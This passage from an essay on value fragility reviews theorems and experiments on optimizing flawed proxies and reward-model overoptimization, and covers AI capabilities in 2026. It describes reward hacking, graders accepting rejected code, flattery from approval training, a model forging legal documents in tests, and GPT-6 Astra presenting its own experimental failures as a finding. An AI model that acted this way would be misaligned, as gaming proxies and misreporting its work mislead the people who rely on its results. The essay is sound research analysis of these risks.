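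To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts and running an automated search for inputs with exceptionally high scores. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous set of results on random text. If a language model used the best input from the search 1 per cent of the time, its divergence would rise by more than 13 units and its average score by less than 0.03. This alone would suggest that optimizing against such reward models is safe. But other researchers had already measured true quality falling under heavy optimization, which shouldn't happen if errors are both light-tailed and independent of value. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

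For value fragility, it matters whether excessive optimization is useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless case the weak Goodhart's law and the harmful case the strong one. They proved that the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal determines which applies. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw on this and later work to argue that the strong law is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They reason that nobody can write the true goal as a formula, so nobody can know how the discrepancy behaves in its tail or predict where optimization will start to do harm. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy, and the measurements by Kwa and colleagues weakly suggest that it isn't heavy for some reward models.

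### Leaving something out

The harmful case is easier to understand when the proxy omits something people want, as with Yudkowsky's mind without boredom. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this kind of error in general. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Limited resources keep the attributes from all rising forever, and each has a minimum value. A robot optimizes a proxy that counts only some of these attributes.

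Their first theorem is that if the robot's efforts settle on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one the proxy counts.

Weak optimization can also help where strong optimization harms without any rare outcome being involved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated a system that recommends online content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. When the proxy included only revenue and engagement, total value rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. Proxies made from the other pairs of attributes also ended in a loss. Total value in this example is the sum of the four attributes, and limited resources keep the sum of their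 squares to 100 or less. While diversity is high and revenue low, giving up a unit of diversity makes room for more than a unit of revenue, so the early trades raise total value. As revenue grows and diversity shrinks, each unit of diversity given up makes room for less revenue, and eventually for less than a unit. Total value then falls while the proxy keeps rising.

The amount of harm depends on how low the neglected value can fall. The philosopher Sven Neth illustrates this with a world that contains only happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can fall below zero, resources limit 2^x + 2^y to at most 20, and true value is x + y. The best world has about 3.3 of each, for a total of 6.6. A robot that maximizes only happiness will end with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a slight gain if it started with 2 of each. In both cases, the final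 value is almost two thirds of the best possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit, meaning that for any level of value u, full optimization leaves people with u or less if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This is true for every continuous proxy that increases with the attributes it counts, and for every attribute it omits, if and only if the following set is compact for every u: the states that satisfy the resource constraint, ignoring the floors, and are worth at least u. Roughly, compactness means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u.

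Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this condition is too weak, because it guarantees a loss only when the floor is low enough, which it may not be. He also finds it too strong, because it excludes every value function with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He instead proposes Actual Balance, a condition that holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every achievable state in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than the current state. The first theorem then implies that a robot whose optimization converges will leave people worse off than they are now.

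Actual Balance seems a reasonable assumption about many things people care about, but being worse off than today is a much weaker conclusion than value fragility. Omitting an attribute leaves "almost nothing of worth" only if the other attributes are nearly worthless without it. If value in Neth's world were happiness multiplied by beauty, the same robot would destroy all of it. Yudkowsky's examples have this form. A magnificent civilization with nobody conscious in it is plausibly worth nothing. A civilization without music would have lost something, but few people would call it worthless. We can't learn from the theorems which omissions would make everything else nearly worthless, because that is a question about human values.

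Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to avoid the loss. If the robot holds constant every attribute the proxy omits, any gain measured by a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. If the robot works without waste and changes the world slowly, people can keep improving their situation by replacing the proxy at short intervals with one that counts whatever matters most at the time. Neth doubts that anyone could do this in practice, because people would need to know how much each attribute matters in each new situation, and they used a proxy because they couldn't measure such things.

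### How close is close enough?

Cross and colleagues asked the more demanding question of whether an AI could still end up with ruinous values if training guaranteed some close match between its values and ours. They call a value function catastrophic if unlimited optimization for it drives expected human value down to the lowest level available, whatever the starting probabilities and method of optimization. They proved results for three kinds of guarantee.

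In a world with finitely many states, each worth between 0 and 1, the guarantee limits the fraction of states about which the AI and humans disagree. If no state is worth a perfect 1 to humans, and the states are not all equally good, a catastrophic value function can satisfy the guarantee exactly when the limit permits at least one wrong state, which is one in four at the junction. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, so an AI could be right about 99.9999 per cent of them, rounded to four decimal places, and still prefer the worst. Humans are safer if they regard some states as perfect. If there are m perfect states and humans use at least three different values, a catastrophe is possible only if the limit permits at least m + 1 wrong states. The AI has to undervalue every perfect state and overrate a terrible one, because otherwise some methods of optimization would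 end at a perfect state.

The second guarantee applies to a continuous world, such as one described by the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Value functions are continuous here and range from exactly 0 to exactly 1. Researchers test states drawn at random from some probability density, and the guarantee is that the AI's valuation differs from the human one by more than α with a probability below β. Cross and colleagues proved that some catastrophic value function meets this guarantee for every human value function and for every α and β between 0 and 1, however small. To construct it, they start with the human value function and add a thin spike that reaches 1 at the worst state. They also trim the function's other peaks and add a matching dip elsewhere. If the spike is thin enough, random tests almost never land on it, but an unlimited optimizer will choose the state at its peak.

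The third guarantee covers an AI that cares about every attribute humans care about and always prefers more of each, but may trade them off at different rates than humans do. It addresses the hope that an AI would be safe if developers left nothing out. Cross and colleagues assume that the achievable combinations of attributes are bounded. The result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of achievable combinations in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Under unlimited optimization, some AI of this kind will hold human value at or below a given level η if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less to humans. For example, a restaurant's AI might care about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet serve as many awful meals as its budget allows. It would not waste ingredients, because an AI of this kind always ends on the frontier. It could reach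 the worst possible outcome only if the set of achievable combinations had an unusual shape.

Cross and colleagues stress that all three results show only that ruinous value functions exist, not that training is likely to find one. They call the function with the thin spike "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural value functions that pass a strict test to serve people well. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each value function. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which may make isolated spikes less likely. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, and Cross and colleagues point out that the choice of language can make the probability of a given function as large or as small as one likes.

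A stronger guarantee, that the AI's valuation is within ε of the human one at every state, would rule out the worst cases. The AI could then overrate its own favourite state by at most ε and underrate the humans' favourite by at most ε, so the state it chose would be at most 2ε worse than the best. If ε were 0.05, people would lose at most a tenth of the scale, even under unlimited optimization. Such a guarantee seems hard to verify, because a single untested region could break it. The AI at the junction fails to meet it because, although it is wrong about only one of the four states, the crash, it is as wrong about that one as possible. If "slightly wrong" means wrong by a small amount everywhere, value fragility is false in this model at any level of optimization.

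Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about human preferences a safe objective must contain. In their model, random behaviour is harmless because causing a catastrophe takes skill. They imagine an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid, with an objective based partly on the number of outages. An incompetent AI will struggle to get any change to the software accepted. A very capable one might reduce outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which could lead to a catastrophic blackout.

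Marklund and colleagues' main theorem gives a minimum number of bits, which is the product of two factors. The first is large when an agent with an arbitrary goal would probably do badly. The second is one divided by the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome if it tried. This second factor arises because the agent needs alternatives when a particular safe outcome is unreachable. Suppose that safety requires a value of 0.5, that the benchmark for arbitrary goals is 0.01, and that the probability of reaching any given outcome is at most one in a billion. The minimum is then about 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 300 megabytes, which is much less than the text used to train a language model. Marklund and colleagues, however, suppose that specifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that an agent might need millions or billions of such outcomes.

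The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Learning from examples works only because that assumption is false. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the result to outcomes that fall into known clusters of equal value. They argue that clustering would hardly help, but their argument assumes that an agent that can reach one outcome in a cluster can reach all of them. This seems doubtful, because an agent that can't produce one exact sequence of events in which the lights stay on can usually produce another.

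Another of their results, which they call Goldilocks' Law, supports the other half of the restricted claim. Even when objectives can contain very little information about human preferences, optimizing some objective with some positive level of pressure gives a better expected result than the best uninformed behaviour. The only condition is that the uninformed options that look equally good sometimes differ in how well they turn out. Like the results of Cross and colleagues, this is only an existence result, and it gives no way to find the right level for a real system.

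### Do ignored variables go to extremes?

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares give a mathematical reason for Stuart Russell's remark that optimizers often push ignored variables to extremes. They write that the fundamental theorem of linear programming guarantees this for a linear objective over a region with flat sides and no dents, and that many practical problems are similar.

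Russell's own word, "often", is more accurate than "certain". The theorem guarantees that if a maximum exists in a bounded region of this shape, at least one corner attains it, but other points may attain it too. Suppose that x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1 and that an AI maximizes x. Any point with x = 1 is optimal, so the AI could leave y where it was. But if x and y share a budget, so that x + y can't exceed 1, the AI must reduce y to zero. So competition for resources is what pushes the ignored variable to an extreme, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. An AI with plans for the whole world would probably find that nearly everything competes for resources, but a chatbot writing a poem has little reason to drive anything else to zero.

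An extreme setting also needn't mean an extreme loss. Suppose people value a unit of x at 1 and a unit of y at 0.95, while an AI values them at 1 and 1.05. People would spend the whole budget on x and the AI would spend it all on y, yet people would lose only 5 per cent of the value. With diminishing returns, even the difference in spending mostly disappears. If people value √x + √y and the AI gives y a weight of 1.1, the AI will spend 55 per cent of the budget on y where people would have spent half, and people will lose about 0.1 per cent of the value. If the AI ignored x altogether, they would lose 29 per cent, which is serious but far from total.

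Carlsmith left open how much optimization it takes to separate values, and how that amount depends on the values. Russell's remark can't settle this, because it explains only why ignored variables tend to move. An argument for value fragility also needs to establish that they move far and that people would find the result nearly worthless. Reward models are a further complication, because they score a whole answer and anything in it can affect the score. The variables they ignore are mainly facts that the text doesn't reveal, such as whether its advice will work.

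### Sensitive to which errors?

These results seem to conflict because they use different definitions of a small error. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a research note from Dovetail, illustrates the difference with two cases. In the first, putting a minus sign in front of a value function changes its description by about one bit, but an optimizer will then produce the worst outcome it can. In the second, loss grows smoothly with distance from an ideal point, so a small shift in that point does little harm. For example, a heating system that aims for 21 degrees when the occupants prefer 20 doesn't become dangerous when an engineer makes it more precise.

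The AI researcher Alex Turner, the reviewer in Section 2 who described fragility as a measure of sensitivity, argued that it makes no sense to ask whether value is fragile without specifying both the error and the process that turns values into outcomes. The same flawed values might lead to disaster in a system that seeks the maximum but do little harm in a milder design such as a quantilizer, which picks at random from its better options. Turner thought that people who disagreed about fragility were often imagining different processes. Another researcher, John Wentworth, partly disagreed with Turner.

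Wentworth argued that a claim about human values is more useful if it leaves out the process, because people can then apply it to many scenarios without reopening the question each time. He proposed asking which measures of distance between values make them fragile. Two goals that a person considers close may be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world. Each scenario would then determine which measure applied.

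In their discussion, the two agreed on a formulation. Let u be the true value of a state of the world and u′ the flawed version. Suppose an optimizer can choose only among some of the states. The question is which errors in u′ leave the best of those states according to u′ nearly the best according to u. The process still matters because it determines which states the optimizer can choose.

Wentworth sketched how this might work near an ideal state, where value falls steeply in some directions and gently in others. For a small displacement d, the loss is about ½ × c × d², where c is the curvature of u in that direction. A displacement of 0.1 loses 0.01 if the curvature is 2, and 1 if it is 200. If the optimizer can move the world only in the gentle directions, its errors cause little loss. If new options let it move in a steep direction, the same error causes a large loss, even though its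 values and the thoroughness of its search haven't changed. Wentworth acknowledged that the sketch has many problems. One is that it describes only small displacements, whereas the spike that Cross and colleagues constructed can be as far from the ideal state as the world allows.

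## How strongly do present AI systems optimize?

The reply from weak optimization assumes that present AI systems are weak optimizers. By late 2026 an AI model had settled a famous open problem in mathematics, and others were completing software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. Whether the assumption is true depends on how we measure optimization and on what the systems are optimizing.

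### Measuring optimization

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a measure that requires a ranking of outcomes and a way of counting them. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred and divide by the number of possible outcomes. The result is the chance of doing as well by luck, and the optimization power in bits is

log₂(1 ÷ chance of doing at least as well by luck)

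If only one random outcome in a million would be as good, the power is about 20 bits.

The answer depends heavily on what we would expect by chance. A chatbot that spells "strawberry" on request has picked one of the 141 trillion possible strings of ten letters, which takes 47 bits of optimization if every string is equally likely. Measured against what a literate adult would write, it takes almost none. Yudkowsky noticed this effect in people who call machines stupid, because they give no credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find them hard. He also conceded that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems.

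*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of proposed measures, compares outcomes with an explicit default distribution, meaning the outcomes one would expect if the system did nothing or took some standard action. For a language model, a convenient default is the model's own behaviour before further training or selection. The KL divergence from that default then measures how far the training or selection has moved the model's behaviour.

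Best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the best, is simple enough to work out. Let u be the share of the model's ordinary answers that score lower than a given answer. Any of the n answers could be the winner, and the other n − 1 must all score lower, so selection makes that answer n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning answers. For those answers ln u averages −1/n, so, if no two answers tie,

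divergence = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Choosing from 16 answers gives about 1.8 nats, choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9, and choosing from a million gives 12.8. Beyond the first few answers, each extra nat requires nearly three times as many answers, so sampling is an inefficient way to optimize hard.

The formula does not account for how good the model was to begin with. At n = 1 the divergence is zero, even if the single answer is excellent. Training that turns a poor model into an excellent one might produce a large divergence, but if researchers then use the trained model as their new baseline, the formula does not count that earlier divergence.

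Other measures count what goes into a search. A comment under Yudkowsky's essay separates power, which an observer can judge from results alone, from effort, which depends on how the search works and the resources each step uses. One measure of effort is the amount of reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and software reinforces whatever scored well. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that companies had greatly increased this training without producing a very large jump in ability. Progress on software tasks did speed up, with the length of task that models could handle doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. A later forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, predicts a slower pace once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computation.

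The time a system spends on each task also measures effort, but it can fall while results improve. Judging optimization by search time would wrongly rank OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol above the later GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 65.7 per cent on a test of computer use at roughly 75 minutes per task, while Astra scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes.

The range of available actions also matters. One of the first comments on Yudkowsky's proposal was that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, so bits of optimization don't measure intelligence alone. This is a problem for a definition of intelligence, but it makes the measure useful here because value fragility concerns what happens to the world, and a rich AI could do more to the world than a poor one of equal skill. GPT-6 Astra can fill in online forms, update a company's customer records, and install and test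 software. These powers go well beyond returning text in a chat window but fall far short of the undiscovered technologies that worry Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Training, tasks and the wider world

Any of these measures could apply to a model's parameters, the solution to a task, or the state of the world. Yudkowsky touched on the difference in a remark about Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Its programmers did their optimizing once, when they built it, while the machine searched for good moves in every game. It was a strong optimizer of chess positions, but nobody thinks it was optimizing anything beyond the board.

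Training optimizes a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Random values would produce gibberish, so the optimization is enormous relative to that baseline. But a highly optimized object needn't optimize anything itself. Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla, whose design would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

A trained model searches for solutions to the tasks people assign. This search can also involve a lot of optimization, which is fairly easy to observe because the person who sets the task says what counts as success.

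In 2009, Yudkowsky feared an AI that reshapes the world according to its own values. This kind of optimization is much harder to measure, because a calculation in bits starts from a preference ranking and nobody has a language model's. He gave the example of a coin that lands in some random-looking pattern over 30 flips, and asked how you could tell that no mind wanted exactly that pattern. He proposed using part of the evidence to infer what the mind wants and part to infer how powerful it is. The hypothesis that such a mind is at work is worth accepting only if it then predicts events well enough to justify the added complexity.

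By that standard, the case for language models pursuing values of their own is weak. We can already predict most of what a chatbot does by assuming that it does roughly what the user asked, in the manner its developers trained. We couldn't predict Claude Opus 4 forging legal documents that way, and behaviour like that, even in contrived tests, is the best reason to suspect that models do pursue values of their own. I would guess that present systems optimize the world for their own values only weakly. The evidence can't establish this, because a system with no such values would look much the same as one that had them but lacked the means to act on them or was waiting for a better opportunity.

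### What AI systems could do in 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A carefully scaled grid gives slightly more, about n^(1 + C/ln ln n) for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this happens for every arrangement.

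In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. For infinitely many values of n, the proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a positive number that stays the same as n grows. Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and had not trained it specifically for mathematics or built it to search through proof strategies. The proof uses algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the whole numbers, and specialists were surprised that this was relevant to distances in a plane.

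Nobody can measure this in bits, because nobody can count the possible proofs. But mathematicians had tried for nearly 80 years without finding such a construction. If strong optimization means reaching outcomes that ordinary behaviour very rarely or never reaches, then the model optimized strongly relative to expert mathematicians.

The evidence on software comes largely from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each task by how long a human expert takes to finish it, then fits a curve relating that time to an AI agent's chance of success. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, compared with about five for Opus 4.5, released two and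 a half months earlier. The 95 per cent interval for the newer estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models were weaker on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

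The research group Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave models its own employees' work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

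*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November follow-up that tested six recent models, including two newer leaders. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. A system that submits its first attempt is doing best-of-n sampling with n = 1, so it does not select among finished attempts. It may still have searched a good deal while reasoning toward that attempt, so this is evidence of weak optimization in only one respect.

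AI systems do not search strongly everywhere that success can be measured. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen 2026) describes an exception. Epoch asked models to invent a method for training AI, the benefit of which can be measured. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the gain from a recent human method it had not seen, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Each attempt at such a task requires an expensive experiment, whereas checking a piece of code can cost almost nothing. So the cost of a check may matter as much as its accuracy.

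### Where the score and the goal come apart

Superhuman search in mathematics is strong optimization, but value fragility also requires the objective to be slightly wrong. A valid proof is very nearly what a mathematician wants when asking for one, and a careful check will expose an invalid one. If the proxy and the goal barely differ, the restricted claim predicts no failure, however hard the system searches. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture is therefore not evidence that slightly wrong values are safe.

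Even here, a small gap remains between a valid proof and what mathematicians value in one. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, commenting on the result, wrote that he asks of any AI-generated proof whether it has taught us something new about the problem. His answer this time was a "moderated yes". A system that searched only for valid proofs might produce thousands from which nobody learned anything.

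The result does refute the broadest form of the reply, that today's systems can't optimize strongly for anything. A defender now has to say that these systems don't optimize strongly for objectives that are wrong in some important way. This position is reasonable but narrower than calling them weak optimizers, and testing it requires looking at other kinds of work.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed 2026) gives several examples of tasks where the score and the goal differ widely. On SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software problems, the programs' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Claude writes persuasive advice about the board game *Dominion* but doesn't play it very well, which Reed attributes to training that rewards advice for looking good. A company could learn little from a benchmark about whether its new model was better at becoming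 president, because only voters can settle that.

Reed is arguing about the pace of progress. He thinks an AI that improved itself inside a data centre, with only benchmarks to guide it, would keep raising its scores without getting much better at anything outside. That failure would waste effort without causing a disaster. A maintainer who rejects a bad repair, for example, loses some time, but the program is no worse than before. The gap between scores and real performance would cause the losses Yudkowsky described only if somebody acted on a flawed result in a setting where the damage was large and hard to undo.

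These findings leave few good test cases for the restricted claim, because its distinctive prediction concerns systems that combine strong search with a wide gap between what is measured and the actual goal. When an automatic check captures the goal well, developers can train hard against it and the resulting systems search strongly, but the check has little error for them to exploit. If the gap is wide, developers often lack a good training signal, and the systems are mediocre. Strong search and a wide gap are most likely to occur together in training on human approval, since companies can collect huge numbers of ratings and a pleasing answer may be a bad one. ChatGPT's period of extravagant flattery is the sort of result one would expect from such training.

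### How strong is strong enough?

Unless someone specifies in advance how much optimization makes slightly wrong values ruinous, a defender of value fragility can dismiss every well-behaved model as "not yet strong enough". A defender could have said this about GPT-4 in 2023, and could say the same about a model that solves problems beyond any mathematician's ability, and later about that model's successors.

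Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to addressing this question in *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, part of the online supplement to their book. They say that ChatGPT isn't going to kill anyone tomorrow, because the AIs of mid-to-late 2025 still had a certain shallowness. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck in loops while playing a Pokémon game, and models that could win gold medals in the International Mathematical Olympiad struggled to read clocks. They add that "it's not clear how long this shallowness will last", and don't name a level of ability or optimization at which it would end.

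Their list is also a poor guide to how strongly a system optimizes. It includes KataGo, a Go program that was one of the best players in the world in November 2022, when researchers found a predictable series of moves that made it blunder worse than an amateur. Two years later, engineers still hadn't made it robust against such attacks. KataGo searched for winning moves with superhuman strength while being shallow in their sense. So even if AI systems stop being shallow, we can't infer from that when strong optimization began.

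Defenders have a fair reason for not giving a single number for the danger point, because it differs from one system to another. In the railway junction example, it depended on how rare a crash was to begin with and how much the AI overrated it.

But they could name a level for a particular system. The reward model described earlier gives a top score to a worthless trick that appears in one answer out of 10,000. If a language model writes 10,000 answers, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one uses the trick, and the divergence is 8.2 nats. Someone who had estimated the trick's rarity could predict that the quality of the winning answers would collapse at around that divergence, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong.

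A threshold in hours of human work would be more familiar but harder to apply. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the growth rate in METR's figures holds up well under different assumptions, but the horizons themselves do not. A systematic error as large as the variation between individual testers would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 12 hours might be 5 or 28. The choice of tasks matters even more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with data from inside two AI companies, using the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Even an accurate time horizon would measure the difficulty of tasks, and a model could complete very difficult ones without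 pushing any flawed objective to an extreme.

A useful threshold would also have to specify what the system is optimizing. If people meant in 2023 that models were too weak at searching for solutions to assigned tasks, that search has since become superhuman in parts of mathematics. If they meant that models don't yet reshape the world for their own ends, they can say the test has hardly begun, but they should also say what would show that it had. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about extreme choices at least suggests looking for options that no human or AI has had before. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture found one such option, in a single area of geometry. Yudkowsky and Soares have not said how many more would be enough, or in which areas of life.

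## What happens when optimization against a learned objective is increased?

Experiments with reward models offer the best chance to test the restricted claim. A test needs a learned objective, a way to increase the optimization pressure on it by known amounts, and a separate measure of how good the results are. Getting that measure from people would require them to judge a great many answers at every level of pressure, so most of these studies use another model's judgments instead.

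### A large model in place of human judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, to predict its preferences. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and recorded the gold scores of the results.

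They raised the pressure in two ways: by best-of-n sampling, with up to 60,000 answers to choose from, and by reinforcement learning. In both cases they measured it by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. With the original model's average gold score counted as zero, two simple curves fitted the data:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

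Here α reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and β how quickly its errors take over. Both depend on the proxy.

Each curve rises to a peak and then falls. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β, and the gain disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Reaching that point takes far more answers, because divergence grows slowly with the number of answers. If quality peaked at 4 nats, or about 150 answers, choosing from 60,000 would still keep two thirds of the best gain. Choosing from about 24 million would be no better than picking an answer at random.

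Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each step starts from the model the last step produced. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. After that, both formulas fall without limit, and Gao and colleagues write of an "unbounded loss of utility". This loss is an extrapolation of the formulas to optimization pressures that nobody applied.

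The best-of-n formula did predict new results well in a fair test over a narrower range. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), and only then ran the experiment with 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Regressional Goodhart alone can't explain the decline, because it only makes the gains smaller than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better because this was true in its training data, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

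Two of their results make it harder to state, in nats, how much divergence from the original model is dangerous. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a threshold measured for one method doesn't apply to the other. Penalizing divergence, the usual safeguard, had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence.

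### Choosing from more candidates

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for best-of-n sampling with several reward models on GSM8K. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems whose answers are either right or wrong, so scoring them doesn't require a gold model.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, looked for the turning point. They trained small proxies on the preferences of a gold model that had learned from human ratings. In some runs, a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, gold scores again rose and then fell. In a separate artificial test, they made a proxy that was right about every answer except the top-scoring 5 per cent, where it ranked worse answers higher. With about 50 or more candidates, a rule that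 spread its choices over several high scorers did about 10 per cent better than always choosing the top scorer.

They also state a theorem. As best-of-n selection gets stricter, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. If this were so, nobody who had passed the peak would need to wonder about a recovery, and nobody would find a second peak beyond the first. But the theorem is too general as stated. Suppose answers are good if the proxy ranks them between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 per cent, and worthless otherwise. The chance that the winner is good is then

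0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n

which is 40 per cent for one answer, 61 per cent for three, 5 per cent for fifty and 99 per cent for five thousand. Quality turns twice. The theorem is correct if true quality itself turns at most once as the proxy's ranking rises, but a proxy with several kinds of error needn't be so tidy. A system could get through one range of pressure, improve for a while, and fail in the next.

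Maier and colleagues hold that nobody can tell in advance at what point more optimization will start to make results worse. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm finds that point for best-of-n, and the formula from 2022 also gives an estimate. Both methods need true scores for a sample of answers. So Maier and colleagues are wrong about tasks that somebody can score reliably, but they may well be right about the rest.

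In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured true quality in a physical simulator, so their results don't depend on a second learned judge. They had a simulated robot arm propose up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A verifier predicted the result of each and picked the one with the best mix of progress and safety. The robot carried out five steps and then chose again, up to 40 times per attempt. The researchers deliberately gave the verifier faults, such as wrong positions for objects or an arm that responded too strongly or too weakly to commands.

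| Tasks and verifier | Candidates | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 cases, faulty verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| All 60 cases, perfect verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| Hardest tasks near people, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Handing over a soda, wrong positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
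| Placing a banana, arm too sluggish | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

Khattar and colleagues chose the last three rows because they showed the effect clearly. The soda and banana figures come from only ten attempts at each setting. Over all 60 cases, more selection helped even when the verifier was faulty. But selection with a faulty verifier achieved about half of the possible improvement in safe completion and only a fifth of the possible reduction in broken rules.

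The records of individual choices explain the poor result on safety. Using saved situations, the researchers applied a rule that never picks a movement the verifier predicts is unsafe. The rule still picked an unsafe movement 95 times with 5 candidates and 161 times with 75. Every extra candidate is another chance for the verifier to misclassify an unsafe movement as safe, and no filter based on the verifier's predictions can remove those errors. With an over-responsive arm and 75 candidates, softer selection also raised safe completion from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent, compared with 43.8 per cent for no selection.

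### Training for longer

Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning and similar methods change the model, so it can produce answers that the original model would almost never have written.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories. At each step, a judge model compared two new stories and training favoured the winner. The writers had up to 8 billion parameters and the judges up to 14 billion. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters rated the results over about 460 steps, using the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons. In one run, with a judge that reasoned before deciding, the writer's rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. By then, a writer trained with an off-the-shelf judge had overtaken it.

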